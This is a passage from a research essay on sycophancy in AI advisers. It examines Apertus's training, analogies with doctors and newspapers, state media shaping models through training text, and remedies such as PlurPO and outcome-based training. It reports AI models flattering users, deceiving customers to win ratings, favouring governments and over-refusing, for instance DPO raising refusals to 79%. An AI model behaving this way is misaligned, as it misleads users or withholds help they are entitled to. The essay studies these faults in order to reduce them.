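| TruthfulQA | 48.1 | 50.8 | 58.0 | 56.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| Refusals | 3.6 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| **70B model** | | | | |
| Charter test | 41.7 | 50.9 | 72.2 | – |
| TruthfulQA | 58.2 | 58.1 | 67.0 | – |
| AlpacaEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 | – |
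| Refusals | 2.9 | 24.7 | 67.6 | – |

The 70B model scored higher on the charter test than the 8B model, although it had skipped the charter stage. The 8B model made most of its gain during DPO, when the judge used a rubric instead of the charter. Either a generally good answer already fits most of the charter, or the test partly rewards general quality. In either case, a high score is weak evidence of candour. GPT-4.1's approval of the 8B model also rose by ten points during the charter stage, so the model got better at both following the charter and pleasing another AI model.

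Refusals are a different problem for an adviser. Some of these requests deserve a refusal, and Xu and colleagues trust only the trend, but DPO raised the 8B model's refusal rate sharply, from 7.6% to 79%. A model that refuses to answer avoids flattery but doesn't help the user, who may then ask a commercial chatbot.

The charter also has a smaller role in the version 1.5 chatbot. For version 1.0, the team recommended a system prompt that summarised the charter, including the instruction to revise conclusions when given stronger evidence. The default prompt for version 1.5 has two sentences, which cover only the model's name, its makers and what it can process. The 70B model therefore has no direct instruction from the charter apart from the 88 examples in supervised fine-tuning, unless whoever runs it adds one.

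### Measuring flattery in Apertus

Xu and colleagues list no test of sycophancy among the benchmarks for version 1.5, and neither does Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the download page for the smaller model. TruthfulQA comes fairly close, since it checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But no user in it states a belief or objects to an answer, so a model could do well on it and still give in to a user who insists.

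Before releasing version 1.0, the team tested Apertus by hand with questions that took a dangerous or silly medical belief for granted, such as why wine baths cure colds or how to use bleach against a virus. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, Apertus mostly avoided confirming such beliefs and did much better than other open models, but it did less well in languages with little training text. They give no rates and call for a more systematic evaluation. The weakness in those languages matters in Switzerland, where a model might correct a mistake in German but agree with it in Romansh.

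The published versions would make a proper test fairly easy. The team has released the 8B base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards, DPO and the charter stage, and the same series for the 70B model without the charter stage. A researcher could run SycEval, the opinion test and ELEPHANT on each version, as Yang and colleagues did with Olmo 3. Comparing the last two 8B versions would show whether training on a public charter made the model more candid.

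An easier check needs no training and no conversations with Apertus. The team has also published the pool of about 6.2 million answers with the judge's marks on all four criteria. Researchers could use Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader to find the answers that wrongly agree with the user, then compare the judge's marks for those answers with its marks for other answers to the same prompts. This would show whether the criteria rewarded flattery, and which did so most. It would test only Qwen3-235B's marks, so the judge in the online stage would need a separate test.

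## What publicly funded services respond to instead of profit

Doctors, teachers and journalists often have to tell people unwelcome things, and some work where nobody profits from the answer. Their behaviour offers a rough test of the weakest step in the incentive argument, that a model's behaviour follows its owner's motive. If a salaried doctor still gives in to patients, removing the fee doesn't remove all the pressure to please. Public services also depend on whoever funds them, so a public model faces pressure to please the government as well as its users.

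### Family doctors and antibiotics

England's National Health Service pays family doctors' practices mainly by the number of patients on their lists, and pays nothing extra for prescribing. A practice therefore earns the same whether or not a patient with a cold leaves with antibiotics, although it can lose income if the patient moves to another practice. Doctors should often refuse antibiotics for a cold, because viruses cause most colds, antibiotics don't work on viruses, and unnecessary use helps bacteria become resistant.

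Doctors seem to lose some goodwill when they refuse to prescribe antibiotics. In 2012 nearly a million patients, 36% of those asked, answered a national survey about their medical practice. Across 7,800 practices, those that prescribed more antibiotics had more satisfied patients, even after allowing for differences in patients and practices. On those figures, a practice that prescribed a quarter fewer antibiotics could expect satisfaction scores only 0.5 to 1% lower, but it would fall 3 to 6 percentile points in the national ranking. An authority that ranked practices by satisfaction would magnify a small difference, much as ranking could magnify a small bias in the training of Apertus.

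Practice averages can't show that the antibiotics caused the satisfaction, since practices that prescribe freely might also be friendlier. In *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, Staub, Pellegrino and colleagues (2022) surveyed 432 individual patients of another public service, the US health system for military veterans, who had seen a clinician about a cold or bronchitis. They found no link between antibiotics and satisfaction. On a scale from 18 to 90, patients who had received antibiotics scored the visit 67.7 on average and the others 66.9.

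Expectations made more difference. Among veterans who correctly remembered whether they had received antibiotics, those who had expected them but not received them rated the visit 16.6 points lower than those who had neither expected nor received them. That figure comes from at most a few dozen people, some of whom were recalling a visit more than two years earlier. If the finding is right, a service could limit how much refusals lower its ratings by changing what people expect before they ask.

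Doctors may also misjudge what their patients want. In a study of people with coughs in several countries, *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, the odds of a prescription were about twice as high for patients who said they expected antibiotics. When the clinician thought the patient wanted them, the odds were about twelve times as high. Yet 95% of the patients were satisfied, and antibiotics made a clear difference to satisfaction only among those who had hoped for them. Some clinicians may have decided to prescribe and then cited the patient's wishes as the reason. But if the impression came first, many were prescribing to meet a demand their patients had not made.

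A reward model is also an estimate of what people want. If it overstates how much they like agreement, training on it can produce a model that flatters people who would have accepted a correction.

Doctors can also take a middle course by giving a delayed prescription, which the patient uses only if the illness doesn't clear up. The *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* reports mixed effects on satisfaction. Two British studies found lower satisfaction, though only one clearly so, and a Spanish study found no significant difference from an immediate prescription. These results give some reason to think that people will put up with an adviser who neither gives in to them nor condemns them, an option that Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery didn't include.

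### What changes when the doctor has a salary

Norway offers a better test of the effect of money. Its family doctors decide whether an employee's illness justifies paid sick leave. Patients can change doctor up to twice a year. About 95% of the doctors are self-employed, and their income depends on how many patients they have and how much they do for those patients. Many of the same doctors also work shifts at emergency centres, where they see patients at random and will probably never meet them again.

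Brekke, Holmås and colleagues (2019), in *Competition and physician behaviour*, compared doctors' own practices with emergency centres in almost two million consultations for ten common acute complaints. They compared each doctor and each patient with themselves, so a lenient doctor or a patient who often asks for sick notes can't explain the result. Doctors paid by activity were about 12 percentage points more likely to issue a sick note in their own practice than at an emergency centre. For doctors on a fixed salary in their own practice, the difference was about 8 points.

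About two thirds of the effect remained when the doctor earned nothing from keeping the patient. Sicker patients can't easily explain this, because emergency centres sent a larger share of their patients to hospital.

Brekke and colleagues explain the remainder with a simple economic model. Patients always like to have a sick note, since they don't have to use it, and word gets round about generous doctors. A doctor paid per patient therefore has a financial reason to be generous. A salaried doctor who cared only about income and leisure would be stricter, because popularity brings more work for the same pay. Since the salaried doctors were also more generous in their own practices, the model implies that they cared enough about their patients' wishes to accept the extra work. If the model is right, much of the leniency that people might attribute to money came from kindness.

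The direction of the result is more secure than its size, and the 8 points are uncertain for several reasons. Salaried doctors handled only about 1% of the consultations. When Norway reformed the system in 2001, doctors already on a salary could keep it, and those who cared least about money may have been the most likely to do so. Doctors may also find it harder to refuse a patient they know well, even if that patient doesn't intend to leave.

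Competition for patients also has benefits. In *Spatial competition and quality*, Gravelle, Liu and colleagues (2019) followed more than 8,000 English practices over eight years. They found that practices with more rival doctors nearby improved slightly in clinical quality and patient satisfaction, and that weaker practices improved most. An AI adviser that can't lose its users might stop flattering them, or the quality of its advice might just decline.

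### Giving in because it is quicker

Doctors sometimes give patients what they want because arguing takes time. *Physicians under Pressure* (Allen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2022) linked repeated surveys of up to 1,072 English family doctors to their practices' prescribing of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria. Doctors can prescribe these without waiting for a laboratory test, which saves time and often pleases the patient, but they do more to spread resistance.

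When doctors reported more pressure, such as from patients' demands or a shortage of colleagues, the broad-spectrum share of their practice's antibiotics rose by 6.4%. This is a small change because the share was only 4 to 8% to begin with. The link is also less certain because the survey measured pressure on individual doctors but prescribing by whole practices.

Over the same years the national trend went the other way. The broad-spectrum share fell from 8% in 2010 to 4% in 2017, while the proportion of doctors reporting considerable or high pressure from patients' demands rose from 65% to 84%. Regulators were discouraging these drugs and monitoring their use. *Awareness of Appropriate Antibiotic Use in Primary Care for Influenza-Like Illness* reports that all antibiotic prescribing by English family doctors also fell by about 8% between 2015 and 2017, and suggests that patients had become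 less likely to ask. Because several things changed at once, the regulators can't be credited with the whole decline. But the decline shows a public service with a specific, regularly measured target moving against its users' demands.

### Students' ratings at a free public college

The United States Air Force Academy is very unlike a business. The government pays for tuition, room and board, and gives students a monthly allowance. Students can't choose their professors in compulsory courses, so a popular professor doesn't attract more students, but students still rate their professors.

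Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records for 10,534 students whom the academy had randomly assigned to professors. All sections of a course had the same syllabus and exams. In introductory calculus, the professors marked the exams jointly, each taking one question for every student, so a generous marker couldn't help their own class. The researchers measured how much each professor raised students' results in that course and how the same students did in later courses that built on it.

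Professors whose students did well in the first course tended to get better ratings, but their students did worse in later courses. The calculus professor who ranked last for students' results in later courses came sixth in the student ratings and seventh for results in the first course. Carrell and West suspect that some professors teach closely to the exam, which they can see in advance. That raises marks and pleases students but leaves them less prepared for harder mathematics.

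This is good evidence that people can win approval for the wrong thing even when no fees, profits or customers are involved. The study doesn't show whether professors teach this way in order to be liked. It also doesn't test generous marking, which the joint marking ruled out. At most universities, professors set and mark their own exams, which gives them another way to please students.

The students rated their professors before anyone could know how they would do in the later courses. Users who click thumbs-up on a chatbot's advice also rate it before they know how it will turn out. The academy could find out afterwards because every student had to take the later courses, but a chatbot's operator usually never learns whether a user's business failed or their sister accepted the apology.

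### Newspapers, their readers and their owners

In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro asked whether American newspapers reflect the politics of their readers or their owners. They found phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. For instance, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said them 35 and 195 times. They then counted 1,000 such phrases in the news pages of 433 daily papers and compared each paper's language with how its local area had voted.

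Differences in readers' politics explained about 22% of the variation in slant between newspapers in the same state. Differences between owners explained about 4%, and the true figure could be zero. Papers with the same owner did have similar slants, but mostly because owners tend to buy papers in similar places. Local papers might also have shaped their readers' politics, so Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the test using church attendance, which predicts how people vote but is unlikely to be changed by a newspaper. The link between readers and slant remained.

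The owners differed in their politics, but most of them had the same interest in selling papers. The finding that ownership hardly mattered therefore doesn't show how a paper with no need for sales would behave, so it is weaker evidence against the fifth step of the incentive argument than it first seems. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate, imprecisely, that a typical paper would lose about 18% of its variable profit if it moved one standard deviation (a typical difference between papers) from its most profitable slant. An owner who would lose this much by ignoring readers will usually follow them, so the study supports the commercial explanation of flattery at least as well as it undermines the importance of ownership.

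Owners did seem to influence coverage when a story affected their own business. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite research showing that newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from a 1996 telecommunications law covered it more favourably. They also warn that their findings may not apply where the state owns more of the media. By the same reasoning, a government that owned a model would have the strongest motive to influence its answers about the government itself.

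### How far a model resembles these professions

The comparison between health services and AI models is strongest in how success is measured. A health authority that ranks medical practices by patient satisfaction and an AI lab that trains on thumbs-up clicks both reward whatever people liked at the time. People liked some of it for good reasons, so the things they liked for bad reasons are hard to separate out.

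The comparison with doctors is weaker on motives. A tired doctor may prescribe to end an argument, and a kind one may hate to disappoint a patient. A model has no other patients waiting, but it could still learn the habits of tired or kind people from their writing. Doctors' medical training, colleagues and fear of losing their licence also limit how far they will go to please someone. This may be why the effects in medicine were mostly modest, but training a model can turn a small preference among raters into a near-constant habit.

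A daily newspaper prints much the same news for everyone, so it can only match the average views of its readers, and a conservative in a liberal city will regularly read things he dislikes. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so it could agree with both spouses in the same divorce.

### Pleasing the government instead

A model that favours its government has a different fault from one that flatters users, though from a single conversation the two can look the same. Suppose people ask whether the government has handled inflation well:

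| | The user supports the government | The user opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Model that flatters users | Praises its record | Criticises its record |
| Model that favours the government | Praises its record | Praises its record |

The difference shows only in the answer the second user gets, so a tester has to ask the same question both as a supporter and as an opponent. The second model would score fairly well on the usual tests of sycophancy, because it doesn't change its answer to suit the user.

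Governments can influence a model through its training text, without owning the model or contacting its developer. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages, for passages that matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, a rate 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

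The researchers then gave Meta's Llama 2 extra pre-training on this kind of material. After only 6,400 documents, the model gave a more favourable answer about Chinese politics than the original version nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The change also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits this. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries where one language is dominant, models also answered more favourably about the government of a country with little press freedom when they used that country's language. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference.

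These last two results could partly reflect flattery. A question in Chinese suggests that the user lives in China and may share its government's views, and a model might adjust its answer to match. The Llama 2 experiment shows that state media can produce the effect through training text alone, but not how much of the gap in commercial models comes from that text. Testers could separate flattery from the effect of training text by keeping the language the same and varying the user's stated beliefs.

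The finding means that a foreign government can influence a public developer's model. If a university in a free country trains a model on web text in many languages, the training data will include some of what other states have published, unless the university filters that text out.

#### Rules for models

Governments also influence models openly. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that US federal agencies buy, which would include any behind a service like America.gov. The order calls for models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and its main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion.

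Parts of the order would suit a candid adviser, such as its call for models to prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It also directs developers not to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, except those the user has prompted. A model that flattered users by echoing their politics might therefore comply, because the order is aimed at the developer's opinions.

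The larger risk comes from who decides what counts as neutral. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers the current administration might consider biased, even accurate ones, and it might have to reassess which answers to avoid after an election.

China's rules go further and apply whether or not the government is a customer. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine state power or national unity. The same rules ask providers to make their answers more accurate. A model can meet both requirements on most subjects, but not on the history of Tiananmen Square, where the political requirement almost certainly takes priority over accuracy.

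These rules may be distantly connected to Apertus, the Swiss public model. Alibaba has to follow them in China, and its Qwen models judged Apertus's answers, including those on controversial topics in version 1.0. Scoring the answers against the Swiss charter may have been enough to keep out any Chinese political preference. A researcher could check by giving the judge pairs of answers about Taiwan, one closer to Beijing's position than the other, and seeing which it scored higher.

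### Keeping the government at arm's length

Public broadcasters have faced this problem for about a century. The usual solution is to have the government pay for the service but make it hard for ministers to direct it. The BBC has a Royal Charter, a legal document that defines its purpose and guarantees its independence. The current charter runs from 2017 to the end of 2027, so it outlasts any single parliament. Most of the BBC's money comes from a licence fee that households pay, and the government sets the fee for several years at a time. A board of 14 runs the corporation, and governments have a say in appointing five of its members, including the chair.

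Each of these protections either delays ministers' influence or makes it less direct. A minister embarrassed by a programme can't cut next month's budget or dismiss the editor. But the government still sets the fee, and in 2022 it froze the fee for two years while prices were rising quickly.

Such a protection failed in the United States. Congress used to approve money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance, so that politicians couldn't immediately punish stations for their coverage. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved, and the corporation shut down. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite Silvio Berlusconi's influence over Italian media as another warning. He owned the main private television channels and, as prime minister, also had power over the public ones.

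The results from 37 countries are more encouraging. Several countries with a very free press, such as Norway and Denmark, also pay for large public broadcasters, so public money doesn't have to bring political control. This doesn't prove that charters and boards prevent that control, because countries that respect the press may simply be more willing to set up such safeguards and leave them alone.

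Among the public AI projects, Apertus comes closest to this model, mostly because universities built it. The Swiss government plans funding for ETH Zurich and EPFL over four-year periods, although parliament still votes on the budget each year. A separate council, the ETH Board, stands between the two universities and ministers. These arrangements protect the universities in general but include nothing specific to Apertus. The Swiss AI Charter gives the developers no legal protection and doesn't oblige them to follow it.

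The other projects have less protection from the government of the day. South Korea's operators face yearly evaluations and budget talks, almost the opposite of multi-year funding, and America.gov is directly part of the executive branch. The Allen Institute for AI has its own board, so ministers can't appoint its managers, but losing its federal grant would still affect it. For a service that people consult about their health, benefits or how to vote, the independent oversight that Sitaraman and Pascal ask for seems at least as important as the choice of model.

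A long charter would also help with slow work, such as testing whether advice turned out well, which yearly evaluations discourage. But a service protected from ministers still needs an audience. The BBC watches its audience figures closely because a fee that most households have to pay is hard to defend if few of them use the service. The operator of a public model with the same protections would still have a reason to track how many people use it.

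## Training and evaluation rules for a public adviser

A public operator without sales targets can accept a model that disagrees with people, but it still has to train one. That means changing which answers the model imitates, what training rewards and what staff count as success. Researchers have tested most of the known methods only on small models, and they have not tested some plausible methods at all.

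### Screening the answers a model imitates

Much of a model's flattery is already present after supervised fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data is a sensible place to start. An AI grader can check whether the user's claim in each example is sound and flag answers that wrongly endorse it. The developer then deletes or rewrites the flagged answers.

The evidence for screening training data is indirect, because Yang and colleagues identified the data that seemed most flattering but didn't retrain a model without it. Blank and colleagues found that training Olmo 3 on the preferred answers alone also made it give in more often, although those answers contained almost no visible flattery. A developer should therefore also test the models that wrote the examples and avoid using examples from those that give in most easily.

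Screening a mixture as large as Apertus 1.5's could take 3.7 million grader calls. It could also require human checks, because graders often disagree about individual answers.

### Matching the sources of preferred and rejected answers

In preference training, a model can pick up the difference between the models that wrote its preferred answers and those that wrote its rejected ones. To limit this, a developer can measure how often each source model gives in to objections, then calculate an average for each side:

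average rate = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of answers a source contributes and s is how often it gives in. If 6,000 preferred answers come from a model that gives in 10% of the time and 4,000 from one that gives in 30% of the time, the average for the preferred side is 18%. The developer then adjusts the mixture until the preferred and rejected sides have similar averages.

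Blank and colleagues used this average for the half of Olmo 3's preference data that came from many models, but they didn't train a model on a deliberately matched mixture. Two of their student models had teachers with nearly equal rates but behaved very differently, so a developer who matches the mixture still has to test the finished model.

The test needs only 11,000 short conversations per source model. Its main drawback is that it leaves developers fewer answers to choose from. Preference training needs preferred answers that are clearly better than the rejected ones, but the more capable models that write them often give in to users more. A developer can avoid this problem by having the model being trained write both the preferred and the rejected answers, as the Swiss team did for the smaller Apertus 1.5.

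### Checking preference data by whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data before training on it. The developer sorts the comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, its topic and how open the user seemed to disagreement. Where raters preferred responses that agreed with a wrong claim, the developer gives those comparisons less weight or collects new ones.

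The audit should also check whether the preference for agreement changes with the stakes. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. A developer who used Chatbot Arena's votes without this check would reward agreement more strongly when a mistake could do more harm.

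Nobody in the Meta study trained a model on reweighted data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Reweighting also leaves fewer useful comparisons, and small categories may need new raters.

A developer could instead use the penalty for wrongful agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived. The penalty only stops flattery from increasing during preference training, so it wouldn't remove flattery the model had already learned from the answers it was trained to imitate.

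### Training on the views of everyone affected

Personal advice has no answer key, and the person asking is usually the only one whose approval counts. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, bring in the other people involved. Their method, PlurPO, works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the user's decision would affect and keeps the three most relevant. If a busy researcher asks whether to let AI write their conference reviews, these might be the papers' authors, the conference official in charge and the researcher's partner.
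2. The model in training writes ten replies. It writes some of them from another person's point of view, so that a few disagree with the user.
3. The frozen copy plays each of the three people and the user, and accepts or vetoes every reply.
4. Replies that nobody vetoed become preferred answers, and replies with at least one veto become rejected ones. The model then trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO.

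The researchers repeated the cycle three times for their main model, Qwen3-8B, and also trained models from three other families. The paper's headline results were:

| Test | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people's endorsement rate on general advice (points) | 0 | 17.8 | 8.0 |
| Endorses a harmful action that the user describes | 0% | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a forum poster whom other readers blamed | 0% | 75.0% | 34.1% |
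| Clears both sides when each tells its version of one dispute | 0% | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The training didn't work without the simulated people. When the researchers removed them and had the model pick its preferred replies, Qwen3-8B endorsed users slightly more than before training. Training it to stay neutral also failed. When a user wrote that he didn't love his girlfriend and had cheated on her, the neutral model replied that his feelings were valid, while the PlurPO model called cheating a betrayal of trust.

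The endorsement rates count only answers that openly approve or criticise, and on general advice most did neither. Across all answers, training improved Qwen3-8B, but it remained softer than human advisers. It openly challenged the user in about 2% of answers before training and 14.5% afterwards, compared with 19% for people. After training, about 66% of its answers still endorsed the user implicitly, compared with 52% for people.

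More training would not necessarily close that gap safely. The rate of open endorsement on general advice fell from 83% after one training cycle to 70% after two and 45% after three. The last figure is slightly below the human rate of about 50%, and the decline showed no sign of levelling off. To decide when to stop, the developer needs some human answers for comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used such answers to tune their settings, but not in the training itself.

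The method also needs adjusting for each model family. At first, the people simulated by Llama 3.1 8B vetoed every reply, which left nothing to learn from. Qwen3-8B answered as if it were a person in the story, complaining of hurt feelings, in 27% of its replies to descriptions of harmful actions. An extra round of training cut this to 5%.

With 1,000 prompts, ten replies, four simulated people and three cycles, PlurPO needs about 120,000 accept-or-veto judgements. The resulting data also worked for a model with 32 billion parameters, so a public laboratory could build the data with a small model and reuse it to train a larger one. But the researchers trained a separate model for each of the four tests, and a public adviser would need one model that handles all these situations.

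### Rewarding advice by how it turned out

PlurPO still relies on judgments made before anyone acts on an answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has raters judge only after seeing a simulated outcome. In its main test, a chatbot in an online shop has every product's details, while the customer has to ask for them. The customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates whether the purchase meets the customer's needs, and the rater then compares the conversations.

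The delay matters because an adviser can change what people expect. Suppose a good purchase is worth 1, a bad one −1 and no purchase 0. A customer needs an 8K television, and the shop has none. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model is 8K and the customer is 90% sure it's true, the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The honest answer seems worth 0 because the customer buys nothing, so training on first impressions rewards the false claim. Once the television arrives, the false claim is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0, so training on outcomes rewards honesty.

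Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models both ways, using a larger Llama model as the rater. They then had 200 people shop with the resulting chatbots:

| | Trained on first impressions | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
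| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

At first, people liked the honest chatbot almost as much as the one trained on first impressions. The effect on ordinary flattery was much smaller. On a separate sycophancy test, the rate was 68.5% for the original model, 66.7% for the honest chatbot and 70.0% for the one trained on first impressions.

A shop is also an easy case because a buyer can check whether a television is 8K. Advice about a marriage is harder to evaluate, since nobody can check whether the marriage would have survived. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the adviser's reason to deceive, as long as the adviser's answer can't influence the simulator's predictions. But a simulator that wrongly predicts that every apology will succeed would still reward bad advice about apologies.

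Real outcomes are slow to arrive and hard to interpret. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated chatbot answers and were asked to rate them again about 44 hours later. Of 182 conversations, 71 had both ratings. Only trust changed significantly, and it mostly fell. Two days may be long enough to judge advice about a recipe, but not advice about a career change.

People's results also depend on more than the quality of the advice they get. In *ShiJianBench* (2026), AI advisers guided simulated investors through real historical markets, and accurate, personalised advice didn't bring proportionally better long-term results.

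Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that late, infrequent outcomes provide little training signal, so developers rely instead on feedback that arrives with every answer. A public service could start with results it already sees, such as whether a benefit application succeeded. To follow up on personal advice, it would have to contact people weeks later, with their consent, and keep records in the meantime.

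### When a candid model becomes stubborn

A model trained to resist pressure may also reject valid input from users. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this by adding valid user input to 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting flattery accepted the input only 27 to 47% of the time. Models trained with a method that rewarded better reasoning accepted it 65 to 80% of the time.

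Leading commercial models show a similar trade-off. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models claims that contradicted their answers, half of which were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same claims came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted them 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5 would score far better on a test of flattery alone, but it also ignored most of the well-supported corrections.

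Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered both rates. The researchers think deference to users is partly an ordinary habit of using whatever information the prompt contains. The models deferred about as much when told that only a private grader would see the answer, which supports this view.

Adjusting a model's activations while it answers has the same side effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this technique on Llama 3 8B, using both sides of each topic. Before the adjustment, the model tended to agree both with users who preferred cats and with users who preferred dogs. The adjustment sharply reduced such agreement, but it also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 20%.

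Whether firmness helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for what happens after a user objects:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the share of first answers that are right, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects after the user objects, and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Objections therefore raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, even though the user gave no reason for them.

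The model needed enough tokens to reason to achieve that result. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, the same model corrected only 12.3% of its errors, and its accuracy fell slightly. In a test that allowed no reasoning, one adjustment to the model's activations stopped it from abandoning right answers but also almost stopped it from correcting wrong ones. A developer who measured only how often the model abandoned right answers would have considered the adjustment a complete success.

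Lee used small models and multiple-choice questions. In personal advice, over-correction means blaming people who did nothing wrong, and PlurPO made this more common on ordinary forum posts. When both sides told their story, the trained model blamed both about as often as it cleared both. A public developer should therefore set a limit for each kind of error before training.

### Rules for running the service

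Bad targets can still undermine good training. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets reward longer use even when a person would be better off with less. The contract or law governing a public adviser should therefore keep return visits and time spent out of the training signal, staff bonuses and the funding formula. Staff can still monitor use to notice breakdowns. Under this rule, South Korea's ministry would have to change its plan to judge its operators mainly by their number of users.

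Before each release, the operator should publish a set of scores and the limits it had fixed in advance. The set should include:

- how often the model abandons right answers, and how often it accepts correct objections, with full-length replies
- how often it agrees with both of two opposite opinions
- how often it clears people whom others blame, and blames people whom others clear
- how these results change with the language, the subject and the user's profile.

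A single average could improve while one of these measures got worse. If the model misses a limit, its release is delayed. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not have to pass such a test. Running the tests costs little compared with training, but delays and embarrassing results are harder to accept.

The operator of a public adviser shouldn't be the only one to test it for flattery. Outside auditors could keep some test questions secret, so that developers can't train the model on them, and compare versions from each stage of training to find where a fault appeared. They would need the right to publish their findings without the operator's approval. If the ministry that runs the service also chooses and pays the auditors, they may hesitate to criticise it, so it would be better for parliament or an independent audit office to do so.

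Stored profiles need limits because they can make models more agreeable, but banning all memory would remove information that helps models correct their mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), correct information from a user's earlier conversations led models to fix 72 to 87% of their wrong answers to moral questions and 38 to 43% of their wrong answers to science questions. Recalling earlier conversations also made models adopt users' false beliefs. Flattery fell sharply when the user had accepted a correction in the earlier conversation.

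An operator could store a user's mistaken belief together with its correction, and keep facts such as age and income separate from opinions. The system would add a fact to the prompt only when it is relevant to the question, and users could inspect and delete what the system stores. The drawback is that users will sometimes have to repeat themselves.

Anderson and colleagues also want users to choose a role for the model: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The model would explain why it disagrees, and the user could overrule it. This respects people's choices, but those who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to choose the coach. A public adviser could make the collaborator its default.

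### If users prefer a more flattering rival

People say they are more likely to return to a model that flatters them, so a candid public adviser may lose some users. Suppose a commercial rival wrongly clears 75% of people who are at fault in a dispute, while a very blunt public model wrongly clears 34%. If half of the public model's users leave for the rival, 54.5% of the original group get the wrong answer. If a milder public model wrongly clears 50% but loses only a tenth of its users to the rival, the figure is slightly lower, at 52.5%. The departure rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured real ones.

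A public operator can't ignore its audience completely, but it doesn't have to treat every lost user as a failure. It could ask people why they left. If the model's answers were slow or wrong, the operator should fix them. If people disliked being told that they were at fault, it could try a kinder explanation and test whether the advice stayed the same. In the shopping study, the more honest chatbot was almost as popular as the less honest one from the start, so candour needn't always drive people away.

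A funder should decide in advance how small an audience it will accept. Otherwise, a fall in use could lead ministers to demand a more agreeable model just before a budget vote.

### What public ownership adds

Companies can use all these training methods. Three of the seven researchers behind PlurPO list an Amazon affiliation, and their code is public. A company could also publish its scores and admit auditors, and a regulator could require both.

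If candour drives users away, a company can't easily keep accepting the lost revenue, but a public operator can stay candid provided its budget doesn't depend on how many users it has. A legislature can also write the ban on retention targets into the operator's legal duties, so that a new manager can't quietly drop it. And a public developer has less reason to keep its training data and intermediate model versions secret, so outsiders can check whether it followed its own rules.

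Public funding doesn't guarantee any of this. A ministry that keeps its contract secret and pays its operators by the number of monthly users gives up most of the advantage. If regulators imposed the same tests on all providers, public ownership would matter mainly where a candid model couldn't cover its costs.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Existing comparisons don't separate the effects of owners, raters and training text. A cleaner experiment would start from one base model, using a version from before anyone added synthetic data to its training. One copy would learn to answer from commercial chatbots' examples, and another from human-written examples on the same subjects and of similar length. Each copy would then write pairs of answers to the same requests from volunteers.

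Four kinds of judge would compare the same pairs:

- **Users:** the people who asked choose the answer they like.
- **Raters:** hired workers choose the better answer to someone else's question.
- **Validity-checked raters:** similar workers first see an expert assessment of whether the user's claim is right.
- **Charter judge:** an AI model applies a published rubric. Its own training shouldn't include commercial chatbots' answers, or it could bring their influence back in.

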